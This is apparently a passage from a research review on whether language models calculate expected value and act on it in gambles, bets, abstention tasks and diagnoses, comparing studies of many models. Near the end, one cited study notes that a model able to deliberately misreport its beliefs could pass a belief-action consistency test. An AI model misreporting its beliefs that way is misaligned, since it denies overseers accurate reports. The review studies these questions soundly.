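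GPT-5.6 seems not to have needed the written reasoning. Its 9.49 appears to be an average over all the conditions, including those in which it answered directly. If so, its direct answers must also have been close to neutral, unless deviations in opposite directions cancelled out. Mikaelson and colleagues did not compare direct answers with reasoned ones in a further test on four of the newest models (Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5), because users cannot switch off reasoning in several of them. Some of the models that follow expected value most closely therefore have no answer-only figure.

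Early models also came closer to neutral when all eleven sure amounts appeared together. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both effects occur because writing out reasoning and seeing the whole list make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount. That is plausible for written reasoning but less so for the list, since multiplying 20 by 0.5 is just as easy with one sure amount in view as with eleven. The list runs from 5 to 15, so a model that simply switched in the middle would look risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues say their general method is to present choices one at a time so that the range cannot serve as a reference point.

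Marks and Vollberg's feeling ratings are another reason to suspect the list. When two of their models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. Rating an outcome involves no expected value, so presenting amounts side by side can make a model's responses more proportional without any expected-value calculation.

Ge and colleagues instructed models to give only the letter of their choice, the letter plus one sentence of explanation, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Most conversational models chose closer to expected value when they had to add a sentence, but they were often further from it with a mathematical explanation than with a sentence. If written calculations were driving their choices, we would expect the mathematical instruction to help most. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much the same way under all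 three instructions.

The wording of these instructions makes the results hard to interpret. A model that follows them literally gives the letter first, so the explanation it writes afterwards cannot have produced the choice. Being told to justify a choice might still affect how the model makes it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

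They attribute the difference between reasoning and conversational models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared openly available models that exist in both versions, including Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B. Each time, the version trained for mathematics or long reasoning made choices much closer to expected value. But such versions also tend to write more before they answer. Training may have taught them to prefer the higher expected value, or it may have taught them to write out calculations that then determine the choice. Comparing the finished models can't show which explanation is right.

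Olmo 3 complicates the claim about training. Its developers started the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already received some of the same training. It still behaved like the other conversational models. Either later training undid the effect, or the effect depends on the model writing out its reasoning when it chooses.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task with four buttons, one of which came up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The models chose which buttons to test for between 2 and 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Longer reasoning made them much better at drawing a conclusion from the results they had, but only slightly better at choosing which buttons to test. The task had no payoffs to weigh, so the result applies to gambles only by analogy.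 If it carries over, written reasoning should help a model combine the probabilities and payoffs it already has more than it helps the model find out what they are.

### From stable choices to a calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues cite the stability of newer models' answers as evidence that these models calculate expected value. A completed calculation gives the same answer however the question is presented, while a judgement may not. Over successive generations, OpenAI's models became both less sensitive to irrelevant details and more risk-neutral. If the models were increasingly calculating expected value and acting on it, that would explain both trends.

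The three most stable of the newest models fit this description very well. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token gamble in 37 ways and, separately, added one of 31 sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that most people choose the certain amount. Leaving out the most variable fifth of these versions, they found that the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by less than a hundredth of a token. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 0.9 tokens in both tests, and by almost 1.5 when the sure amounts appeared together instead of separately. These figures make Claude Opus 5 the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues at one point describe it as the most stable.

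However, stability shows only that a model follows some fixed rule. A model that always chose the sure amount would be perfectly stable. Mikaelson and colleagues found a less extreme case in realistic scenarios where the low outcome had a drastic stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models favoured the safe option even when it had the lower expected value, yet rewording moved their switching points by only 1% to 6% of the range of sure amounts. In three scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, rewording moved them by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that choices are stable when a scenario lets the model settle on a single rule, whether or not that rule is expected value.

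So the argument depends on the models being risk-neutral as well as stable, and their neutrality does not extend far beyond the token gamble. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. The gap grew from about 5% to about 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt included the expected value, so difficulty in calculating it cannot explain the growing caution.

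Bernoulli's logarithmic rule might explain some of that caution. Someone following it who already had about $6 million would be practically neutral at $10 and would value the largest gamble at 8% below its expected value, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But even someone with nothing would value that gamble at only 13% below, since √(5 × 15) ≈ 8.66. Claude Sonnet 5 valued it at 24% below, far more than the rule allows. Its 10% discount at the smallest stakes would fit the rule only for someone with about $3. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest instead that models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or that safety training may have made them cautious about serious consequences. They accept that stable, neutral choices in the token gamble do not show that models maximise expected value in general.

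Two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every level of stakes. Llama 4 Maverick had hardly responded to expected value in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. The two experiments differ in many ways, but an obvious possibility is that Llama 4 Maverick compares expected values when the prompt supplies them and seldom calculates them itself. If so, its neutrality would be evidence that it compares expected values, but not that it calculates them.

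The recipient of the tokens can also affect a model's choice, though it doesn't change the gamble's expected value. Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human, so comparing expected values cannot fully explain its choices. Five of the nine models in this experiment treated recipients differently, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the recipient, which is consistent with the claim that it only compares expected values.

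The older models are another problem for the argument, because most of them calculated the expected value correctly too, even in replies where they chose against it. So the generations seem to differ less in whether they calculate than in how much weight they give the result. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude much the same, writing that newer models "compute EV and act on it".

Tak and colleagues tested how easily other considerations can outweigh an expected-value calculation. They varied the difference in expected value between a gamble and a sure amount, and measured how often Qwen3-4B gambled. Without an emotional prompt, its choices switched sharply at the point where the two options had equal expected value. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however favourable the gamble. When prompted to act angry, it gambled more often, even when the gamble had the lower expected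 value. In their illustrative example, the model writes that expected value favours the gamble but declines it because the user wants it to show fear.

A model told to act afraid may just be following instructions, which would tell us little about its ordinary choices. Tak and colleagues therefore also used steering, adding a direction associated with an emotion to the model's activations without naming the emotion in the prompt. The effects were smaller and less reliable than those of prompting, but they went the same way. Steering towards fear made the model more cautious, though it still gambled more often as the EV margin grew. An influence absent from the prompt can therefore shift a choice that still depends on expected value. The steering did leave some trace in the text, because the steered model's reasoning sounded emotional, while a model told to act afraid reasoned calmly about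 fear.

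## Correct calculations followed by contrary choices

The replies that Mikaelson and colleagues collected include thousands of cases in which a model calculated that a gamble was worth more than a sure amount and then took the sure amount. These cases show that comparing expected values does not always settle a model's choice. They don't show whether the comparison influenced the choice at all.

### What the replies give as reasons

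Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families (GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, for example). Two language models from outside those families judged the 13,538 contrary replies. The researchers gave each judge the question, the reply, the choice and the correct expected values, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. They kept a category only if the judges agreed on it well beyond chance. The categories they kept had a Cohen's kappa between 0.66 and 0.95, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

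Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their contrary replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. The rate was lower for GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation therefore doesn't explain most contrary choices. The older models usually made them because of the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 based their choice on the scenario instead of the expected value more often than any of their successors did.

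In one reply, Claude Opus 5, which the researchers examined separately, had to put a teachers' pension fund into either a guaranteed return of 6% a year or a risky investment with equal chances of returning 12% or 2%. It wrote that the risky investment had the higher expected return, 7% against 6%. But it chose the guaranteed 6%, after arguing that a pension fund owes fixed sums, that a shortfall would hurt people who could not make up the loss, and that surplus returns would do much less good.

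Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario was larger for the newer model in all seven families. For GPT, it rose from 35% to 93%. The newer model also chose the lower expected value less often in every family except GLM.

### Whether newer models act on the sum

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that older models already calculated expected value and that newer ones act on it, but the first half of this conclusion is too general. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 54% of all its replies, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6, so in that family calculating it also became more common.

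The second half is a claim about causes, but the judges could only sort the reasons that the models gave. Their agreement shows that the replies were clear, not that they were accurate. Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that models' explanations reveal why they behave as they do, and note that the explanations they quote come from visible output rather than reasoning traces. A model that reasons before its visible reply may have already chosen when it writes the calculation that a judge reads.

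When Claude Opus 5 took the gamble, it often discussed the same kinds of considerations as when it refused, but decided they were not enough to justify refusing. A reader therefore could not have predicted its choice from the considerations alone.

The choices themselves provide better support. Mikaelson and colleagues first measured how each model handled bare gambles, then checked whether adding a scenario or a recipient moved its switching point. Context moved the switching point in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. The change was much larger in some families. Out of 21 cases per model, context moved the switching point in 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. For each of their successors, it did so in at most one case, the investment decision. So the scenario did lose influence in those families, regardless of what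 the replies left out. This does not show that the written calculation gained influence, because the prompt supplies the same numbers.

The expected value was missing from about 6% of GPT-5.6's replies overall, but from 38% of its contrary replies, those that chose the option with the lower expected value. Taken at face value, these shares mean that GPT-5.6 made contrary choices roughly ten times as often when it wrote no expected value as when it wrote one. For GPT-4o the shares were 46% and 48%, so it made contrary choices about equally often either way. This is what one would expect if only GPT-5.6 acts on its calculation. But the comparison is rough, because Mikaelson and colleagues weighted the overall shares equally across scenarios and sure amounts and may not have weighted the shares among contrary replies that way. GPT-5.6 may also leave out the calculation in just those cases where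 something else has already inclined it towards the safe option.

### The knowing-doing gap

The knowing-doing gap is a model's failure to act on knowledge it demonstrably has. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. On each turn, the player must choose between the button with the best rewards so far and a less-tried one that might be better.

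The upper-confidence-bound rule handles this trade-off by giving each button a score and pressing the button with the highest. The score is the button's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about it. In the simple version that Schmied and colleagues used for their training examples, the score of a button pressed n times is

score = average payoff + √(1/n)

Suppose a red button has given an average reward of 0.6 over nine presses, and a blue one gave 0.2 on its only press. Red scores 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and blue scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so a player following the rule presses blue despite its lower average. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the player must try every button before the averages affect the choice. As in an expected-value decision, the player calculates a number for each option and takes the option with the highest, although the score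 here is not an expected value.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in the text was also the one with the highest true score, and 87% of the reasoning passed. After correct reasoning, the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what they call the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (If these are shares of all presses, as the layout of their results may imply, the model followed 24% of its correct reasoning.)

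These numbers may be weaker evidence than they appear that a model can calculate correctly and then choose otherwise, because of how the errors and tests are defined. Once the model has tried every button, the best button it has tried is the best button overall, so a greedy error can happen only while some button remains untried. At that stage the highest score is infinite, and the model passes the test of knowing if it writes that untried buttons score infinity. The test of doing then requires it to treat infinity as larger than an ordinary number.

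In the one full reply that Schmied and colleagues print, the model fails at this point. It had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and the other buttons infinity. (It also wrote green's average as 0.92, when its own figures give 0.79, but this could not affect which score was highest.) It then stated that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The press contradicts the scores but follows the written comparison, so the mistake is visible in the text at the third of the four steps from inputs to choice, before the choice itself.

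Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Gemma2 27B came close to the rule's performance when it was made to try every button once at the start. It seems to have chosen well among buttons it had tried and badly when the rule called for a new one. It is unknown how many of the other failures were slips in the written comparison, so the 21% is best read as an upper limit on how often the model followed its scores, not as a measure of how often its text and its choice disagreed.

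### Fine-tuning and later models

Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding reasoning that led to high payoffs. Both versions then lost less of the possible payoff to bad button presses, and the smaller one tried 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. That is plausible, but their evidence is that the smaller models played better. They do not report repeating the test in which the 27-billion-parameter model wrote out its scores and then did not act on them.

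Two of their comparisons bear more directly on whether a model needs to write out scores. When the smallest model was trained on rewards without writing any reasoning, it barely reached the level it had shown before training when it did write reasoning. But models trained to copy an expert player did about as well as the expert, whether the examples included the written scores or only the presses. So, at least in a game this simple, a model can learn to act in line with the scores without writing them.

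*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test before and after training, with three buttons. The training taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. Before training, the model identified the best button in 13.7% of its steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those. Afterwards, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Both rates improved, but pressing at random would match a correct identification about a third of the time. Because the model so seldom identified the best button, the results also provide little evidence about choices that follow a reliable calculation.

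The gap persists in newer systems, though the recent evidence comes from tasks without gambles. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested systems in a simulated household and paired each decision with separate factual questions about the same situation. Every strong system, including a reasoning model, erred mainly by failing to act on facts it could report correctly. Some systems failed to combine the facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next goal. One system read its surroundings almost perfectly, yet its score rose 16 points when it was told the next goal, a gain that supplying more facts could not produce. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving around a grid reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway. This happened in three examples picked as illustrations, which don't show how often it occurs.

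The replies that Mikaelson and colleagues studied are the better guide to how models handle gambles with stated odds. In those replies, most newer models seldom choose against expected value. Acting on a comparison between two numbers is probably much easier than acting on everything one knows about a room.

### Outweighed, or without weight

When a model correctly calculates that a gamble has the higher expected value but refuses it, the model may have given the calculation some weight and found that other considerations outweighed it. Or it may have given the calculation no weight and would have refused whatever the result.

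The wording of a reply is weak evidence of whether a calculation drove the choice, because models can mention considerations that don't affect their answers. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning and then predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. In one version, they replaced the human choices with artificial ones that always favoured the higher expected value. The model's reasoning soon centred on calculating and comparing expected values, but it still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which had no bearing on which answers were rewarded. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt still described the task as one about people.

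Changing the EV margin offers a better test. If the calculation has weight, contrary choices should become rarer as the margin in favour of the gamble grows. The scenario has to stay fixed, since otherwise a change of story could account for the difference. A simple model of the choice makes the prediction exact:

P(contrary choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(wm − s))

Here m is the EV margin in favour of the gamble, w is the weight the model gives to each token of margin, and s is the scenario's pull towards the sure amount. Suppose a story about an anxious owner sets s to 2 in the token gamble. If w is 1, the model refuses the gamble 73% of the time when the alternative is a sure 9 (m = 1), 50% of the time for a sure 8, and 12% of the time for a sure 6. If w is 0, it refuses 88% of the time in all three cases.

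A model may also switch all at once. On bare gambles, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash began to gamble as soon as the sure amount fell one step below the expected value, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several scenarios. An abrupt switch is equally good evidence that expected value affects the choice, provided the experimenter tests margins on both sides of the switch. If the range is too narrow, a scenario that strongly favors one option can make the choice rate look flat even though a larger margin would have changed the choice.

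Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure amount within each scenario, so their results contain a version of this test. They counted a case as usable only if the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount within the range offered, without clear reversals. The older models did so in 131 of 147 cases and the newer ones in 141. So in most scenarios, even the models that most often followed the story over the numbers stopped doing so once the gamble was good enough. This favours the view that the numbers had been outweighed. The evidence is less clear for the replies that the judges read, because the published breakdown of reasons averages over all the sure amounts. A breakdown by margin, restricted to replies with a correct expected value, would be more informative.

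In at least one scenario, the expected values seem to have had hardly any effect on the choice. The model had to choose between rules that let it make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review and rules with equal chances of allowing 80 or only 10. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 calculated that the gamble was worth 45 decisions on average, chose a certain 14, and explained that expected autonomy was the wrong thing to maximise. That explanation fits its measured switching point in this scenario, which was close to 10, the gamble's worst outcome. It preferred the fixed number almost however much higher the gamble's average was. A model can therefore calculate an expected value, openly dismiss it and choose on other grounds, so a calculation that doesn't affect the choice is not always a rationalisation.

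The pension reply suggests a different prediction, that a larger premium might have changed the model's choice. In that reply, Claude Opus 5 objected that the risky fund offered only a small premium for its risk. Raising the good outcome from 12% to 20% while keeping the story the same would test this. If the model still refused as often as before, the size of the premium would seem not to have influenced its decision.

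If an experimenter changes only the sure amount, a model might be responding to that amount directly. It could refuse a gamble whenever the sure sum seemed large enough to live on, regardless of what the gamble was worth. In the token gamble, the experimenter can raise the margin from 1 to 3 by lowering the sure amount from 9 to 7, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, or raising the prize from 20 to 24. If contrary choices fall by about the same amount each time, the model is probably responding to something close to the margin rather than to one of the numbers used to calculate it.

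### An unwritten sense of the margin

Even if contrary choices became rarer as the gap between the options' expected values grew, that would not establish whether the written calculation drives the decision. The model could instead form a rough estimate, directly from the prompt, of how much better one option is. That estimate would grow along with the calculated gap because both depend on the same numbers, so contrary choices would become rarer in either case.

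Zhu, Xie and colleagues also trained the same model to predict people's choices directly, without writing out its reasoning. On 1,462 new problems, this version did about as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning, with a mean squared error of 0.0144 compared with 0.0148, a difference well within chance. Both were typically off by about 12 percentage points. The version that reasoned wrote out the expected values and adjusted its prediction to the size of the difference between them. The other version must have picked up much the same information from the gambles without writing it down.

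The two versions had different training, so this does not show that the reasoning had no effect in the model that wrote it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also swapped reasoning between the trained and untrained models, and concluded from this and other checks that better reasoning contributed to better predictions. The models were also predicting how a crowd would choose, rather than choosing themselves. But the margin test would need to assume that a model can respond to the size of the margin only through its written calculation, and this result removes that assumption.

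Arithmetic mistakes could in principle show whether the choice follows the calculation or an impression of the prompt. If the model wrongly values the token gamble at 8, its calculation favours a sure 9, while a sound impression of the prompt favours the gamble. In the few contrary choices that the judges attributed to miscalculation, the model chose the option favoured by the wrong number. A comparison also needs the replies in which the model wrote a wrong number and still chose the better option, which a list of contrary choices excludes by definition. Even then, natural mistakes would be hard to interpret, because a model that already leans towards the sure amount may be more likely to write down a number that favours it.

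## Stated probabilities and the decisions they imply

In most of the gambles discussed so far, the prompt gave the odds. When a model has to estimate a probability itself, experimenters can ask for its estimate, work out which action that estimate implies, and check whether the model takes that action. Some have found that models' actions barely depend on the probabilities they state, while others have found that models usually act as their stated probabilities imply.

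### The decision threshold

Suppose a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, while declining scores nothing. If the event has probability p, the expected value of the bet is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1

A bet that wins r with probability p and otherwise loses 1 has an expected value of p(r + 1) − 1, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). This probability is the decision threshold, above which betting has a higher expected value than declining. The threshold is one in three when r is 2 and one in ten when r is 9. A model that puts the probability of winning at 20% should therefore decline the bet that wins 2, which has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, and take the bet that wins 9, which has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

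The probability needed to justify acting is high when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If a correct exam answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and a blank scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 90% when it is 9, and about 99% when it is 100.

These thresholds are for a risk-neutral chooser. Someone who ranks options by expected utility also has a threshold, but it may be in a different place. If she holds w points and u gives the utility of each total, she should take the bet that wins r or loses 1 when p exceeds

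(u(w) − u(w − 1)) / (u(w + r) − u(w − 1))

If a bet's possible gain is r times its possible loss, a risk-averse chooser needs a probability of winning higher than 1/(r + 1) to accept it, but this threshold still falls as r rises. A model that declines a bet with positive expected value at its stated probability may therefore just be cautious. It is more worrying if the model's choices stay the same when the payoffs change enough to move the threshold past its stated probability.

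### Penalties that barely change behaviour

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the penalty for a wrong answer. Its framework, RiskEval, lets a model answer a question or abstain. A correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses an amount stated in the prompt, up to 100 points. The models should have abstained more as the penalty rose, but they kept answering almost every question.

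On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the researchers compared ten models' decisions about whether to answer with the decisions implied by their stated confidence. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, the rate of agreement ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect.

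Some of these mismatches are minor. The thresholds at these penalties run from 91% to 99%, so a model that answers with a stated confidence of 90% is only 1 to 9 percentage points below the threshold. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that when GPT-4.1 mini went against the rule, its stated confidence was about 7 points from the threshold on average. GPT-5 nano's mismatches were much more serious, with an average distance of about 46 points.

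The researchers also applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. This improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated numbers therefore contained useful information that the models had not acted on. But the models were so overconfident that all ten scores were still negative, while a model that never answered would have scored 0.

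The models also state much the same confidence whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues count this as a fault, but here the models seem to be right, since the chance that an answer is correct does not depend on the penalty.

According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Pal and colleagues (2025) found that well-calibrated models did not necessarily act consistently with the uncertainty they reported. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely are true. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that models' actions can be inconsistent with their stated beliefs in a game with hidden information. It also describes work in which models' actions often contradicted the confidence they stated separately when they bet on prediction markets, used tools or faced a challenge from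 a user.

A mismatch can also arise because the model misunderstands the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models, all now old, for fair betting odds on their own answers. A model that is 80% sure should give odds of 4 to 1. When asked only for the odds, GPT-4o gave 1 to 1, which implies 50% confidence, for 81% of its answers. The researchers concluded that it did not understand betting odds.

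### How often models calculate when the stakes are stated

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models in this position write out an expected-value calculation. Six older models answered multiple-choice questions from three exams or refused to answer them. They were told how many points a right answer won and a wrong one lost, and refusing scored zero. When a right answer won 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, answering was worthwhile only above 89% confidence. When a right answer won 8 and a wrong one lost 1, the threshold was 11%, so even a blind guess among the four options was worthwhile.

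The models handled both extremes badly. In one condition, a right answer won nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues kept the same scoring but replaced the questions with a gamble on which of four boxes held a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh the payoffs when the odds were obvious and there was no question to answer.

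The researchers suspected that the models had trouble combining three skills: answering the question, estimating their confidence, and reasoning about expected value. To address this, they tried a stepwise prompt, which listed the skills in order for the model to work through in a single reply, and prompt chaining, which gave each skill its own prompt and passed its output to the next. The table gives the average scores when a right answer won 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. A model would score 1 if it answered every question correctly and 0 if it refused them all.

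| Exam | Score with payoffs stated | Score with stepwise prompt | Score with prompt chaining | Replies with an expected-value calculation (stepwise, chained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 | 4%, 42% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 | 11%, 54% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 | 9%, 50% |

Chaining made the models much more likely to write an expected-value calculation and improved their scores, but hardly changed their accuracy on the questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that chaining brings out an ability that the combined task had hidden. However, the results for individual models do not all support the idea that writing the calculation raised the scores. On the medical exam, GPT-4o mini wrote one in only 1.5% of its chained replies, yet its score rose from −0.84 with the stepwise prompt to −0.08. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one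 in 45% of its chained replies, and its score rose only from −0.57 to −0.32.

GPT-4o mini may simply have become more likely to refuse to answer, which helps when the penalty for a mistake is large but hurts when it is small. On GPQA, where a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, chaining cut the model's score from 0.32 to 0.14.

GPT-4o looks more like a model that acts on its calculations. It wrote an expected-value calculation in at least 92% of its chained replies on every exam, and chaining did not lower its score when it should have answered everything. Its GPQA results also depended sharply on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 8 points, it scored −0.05, so it probably refused most questions. With a penalty of 4, it scored −1.12, so it must have answered most of them. One explanation is that its stated confidence usually lay between 80% and 89%, the thresholds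 for answering under the two penalties, and that it followed the calculation each time. If so, the calculation drove the decision, but the stated confidence was too high, because GPT-4o answered only about half of these questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues print two replies that show how much the calculation could matter. In both, confidence is 95%, a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 8. One reply includes the calculation 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and ends with a decision to answer. The other includes no calculation and rests on the claim that the potential loss outweighs the potential gain, which compares the sizes of the payoffs without weighting them by probability.

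Chaining also helped reasoning models, at least in early 2025. On GPQA, with an 8-point penalty for a wrong answer, it raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. Much of the evidence of a gap between confidence and action may therefore come from replies in which the model never calculated an expected value, which is a different fault from writing out the calculation and ignoring it.

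### A threshold fitted to the model's own choices

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found much closer agreement. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The fixed reply format left no space for a calculation, and the researchers had switched off the models' hidden reasoning.

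They then looked for the threshold in stated probability that best separated the contracts each model accepted from those it declined. They did this separately for each amount the model had won or lost so far, because a rational chooser's threshold can depend on her wealth. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions.

Given the payoffs, a risk-neutral chooser would accept any contract it had more than a 50% chance of completing, but the models generally behaved as though their threshold was higher. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It may partly reflect their instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they were not confident of completing.

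Consistency with a threshold fitted afterwards is also an easy standard to meet. A model that accepted every contract would fit perfectly, because any threshold below its lowest stated probability would match all its decisions. By the same standard, a RiskEval model that never abstained would count as perfectly consistent at each penalty. Barkan and colleagues kept the payoffs at $1, so their experiment could not show whether the models' thresholds would change with the stakes.

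Their results suggest that the stated probabilities were a bigger problem than the decisions. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, yet every model still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures. Even so, Claude's Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they gained experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. For many of the larger models, the acceptance rate fell much further than the average stated probability. This can happen if many of a model's estimates lie just above its threshold, so that a small loss of confidence reverses many decisions.

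### Tests that do not assume a payoff

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did not have to choose a threshold. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The prompts stated no payoffs. They derived two conditions that the answers should meet if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, whatever value the model places on each outcome.

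Their sufficiency condition requires the stated probability to reflect all the information about the patient's disease status that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 have it. Among the other 60, only 10 do. The 30% is right on average, but the diagnoses separate a group with a 50% rate of disease from one with a 17% rate. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the stated probability.

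The monotonicity condition requires that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient has the disease. If a model diagnosed the disease more often at a stated 20% than at a stated 60%, no sensible set of values could explain its choices. Both conditions are needed. A model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would pass the sufficiency test because its diagnoses would contain no information.

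Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and the low-reasoning version of GPT-5, the reduction could be due to chance.

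The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the condition, six were consistent with a weaker version that lets choices stay level, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever clearly violated it. Stated probabilities from the stronger models therefore seem to be good but incomplete summaries of what their decisions depend on.

Yamin and colleagues caution that passing the test would show only that a model's answers look like those of some roughly rational chooser who holds the stated belief. A model capable of deliberately misreporting its beliefs could also pass.

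### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number could account for many of a model's answers about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

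For every case, they collected 16 outputs in response to separate prompts. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five verbal descriptions. The other 13 were decisions. One simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 used four values of r (2, 4, 9 and 19), each presented in three equivalent ways. When r was 9, the kidney disease prompts were:

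- to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%;
- to accept or decline a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise;
- to decide on screening, given that missing a case was nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

All three have a threshold of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. The other values of r give thresholds of 33.3%, 20% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities vary randomly around z. The chance of taking an action depends on z as follows:

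logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

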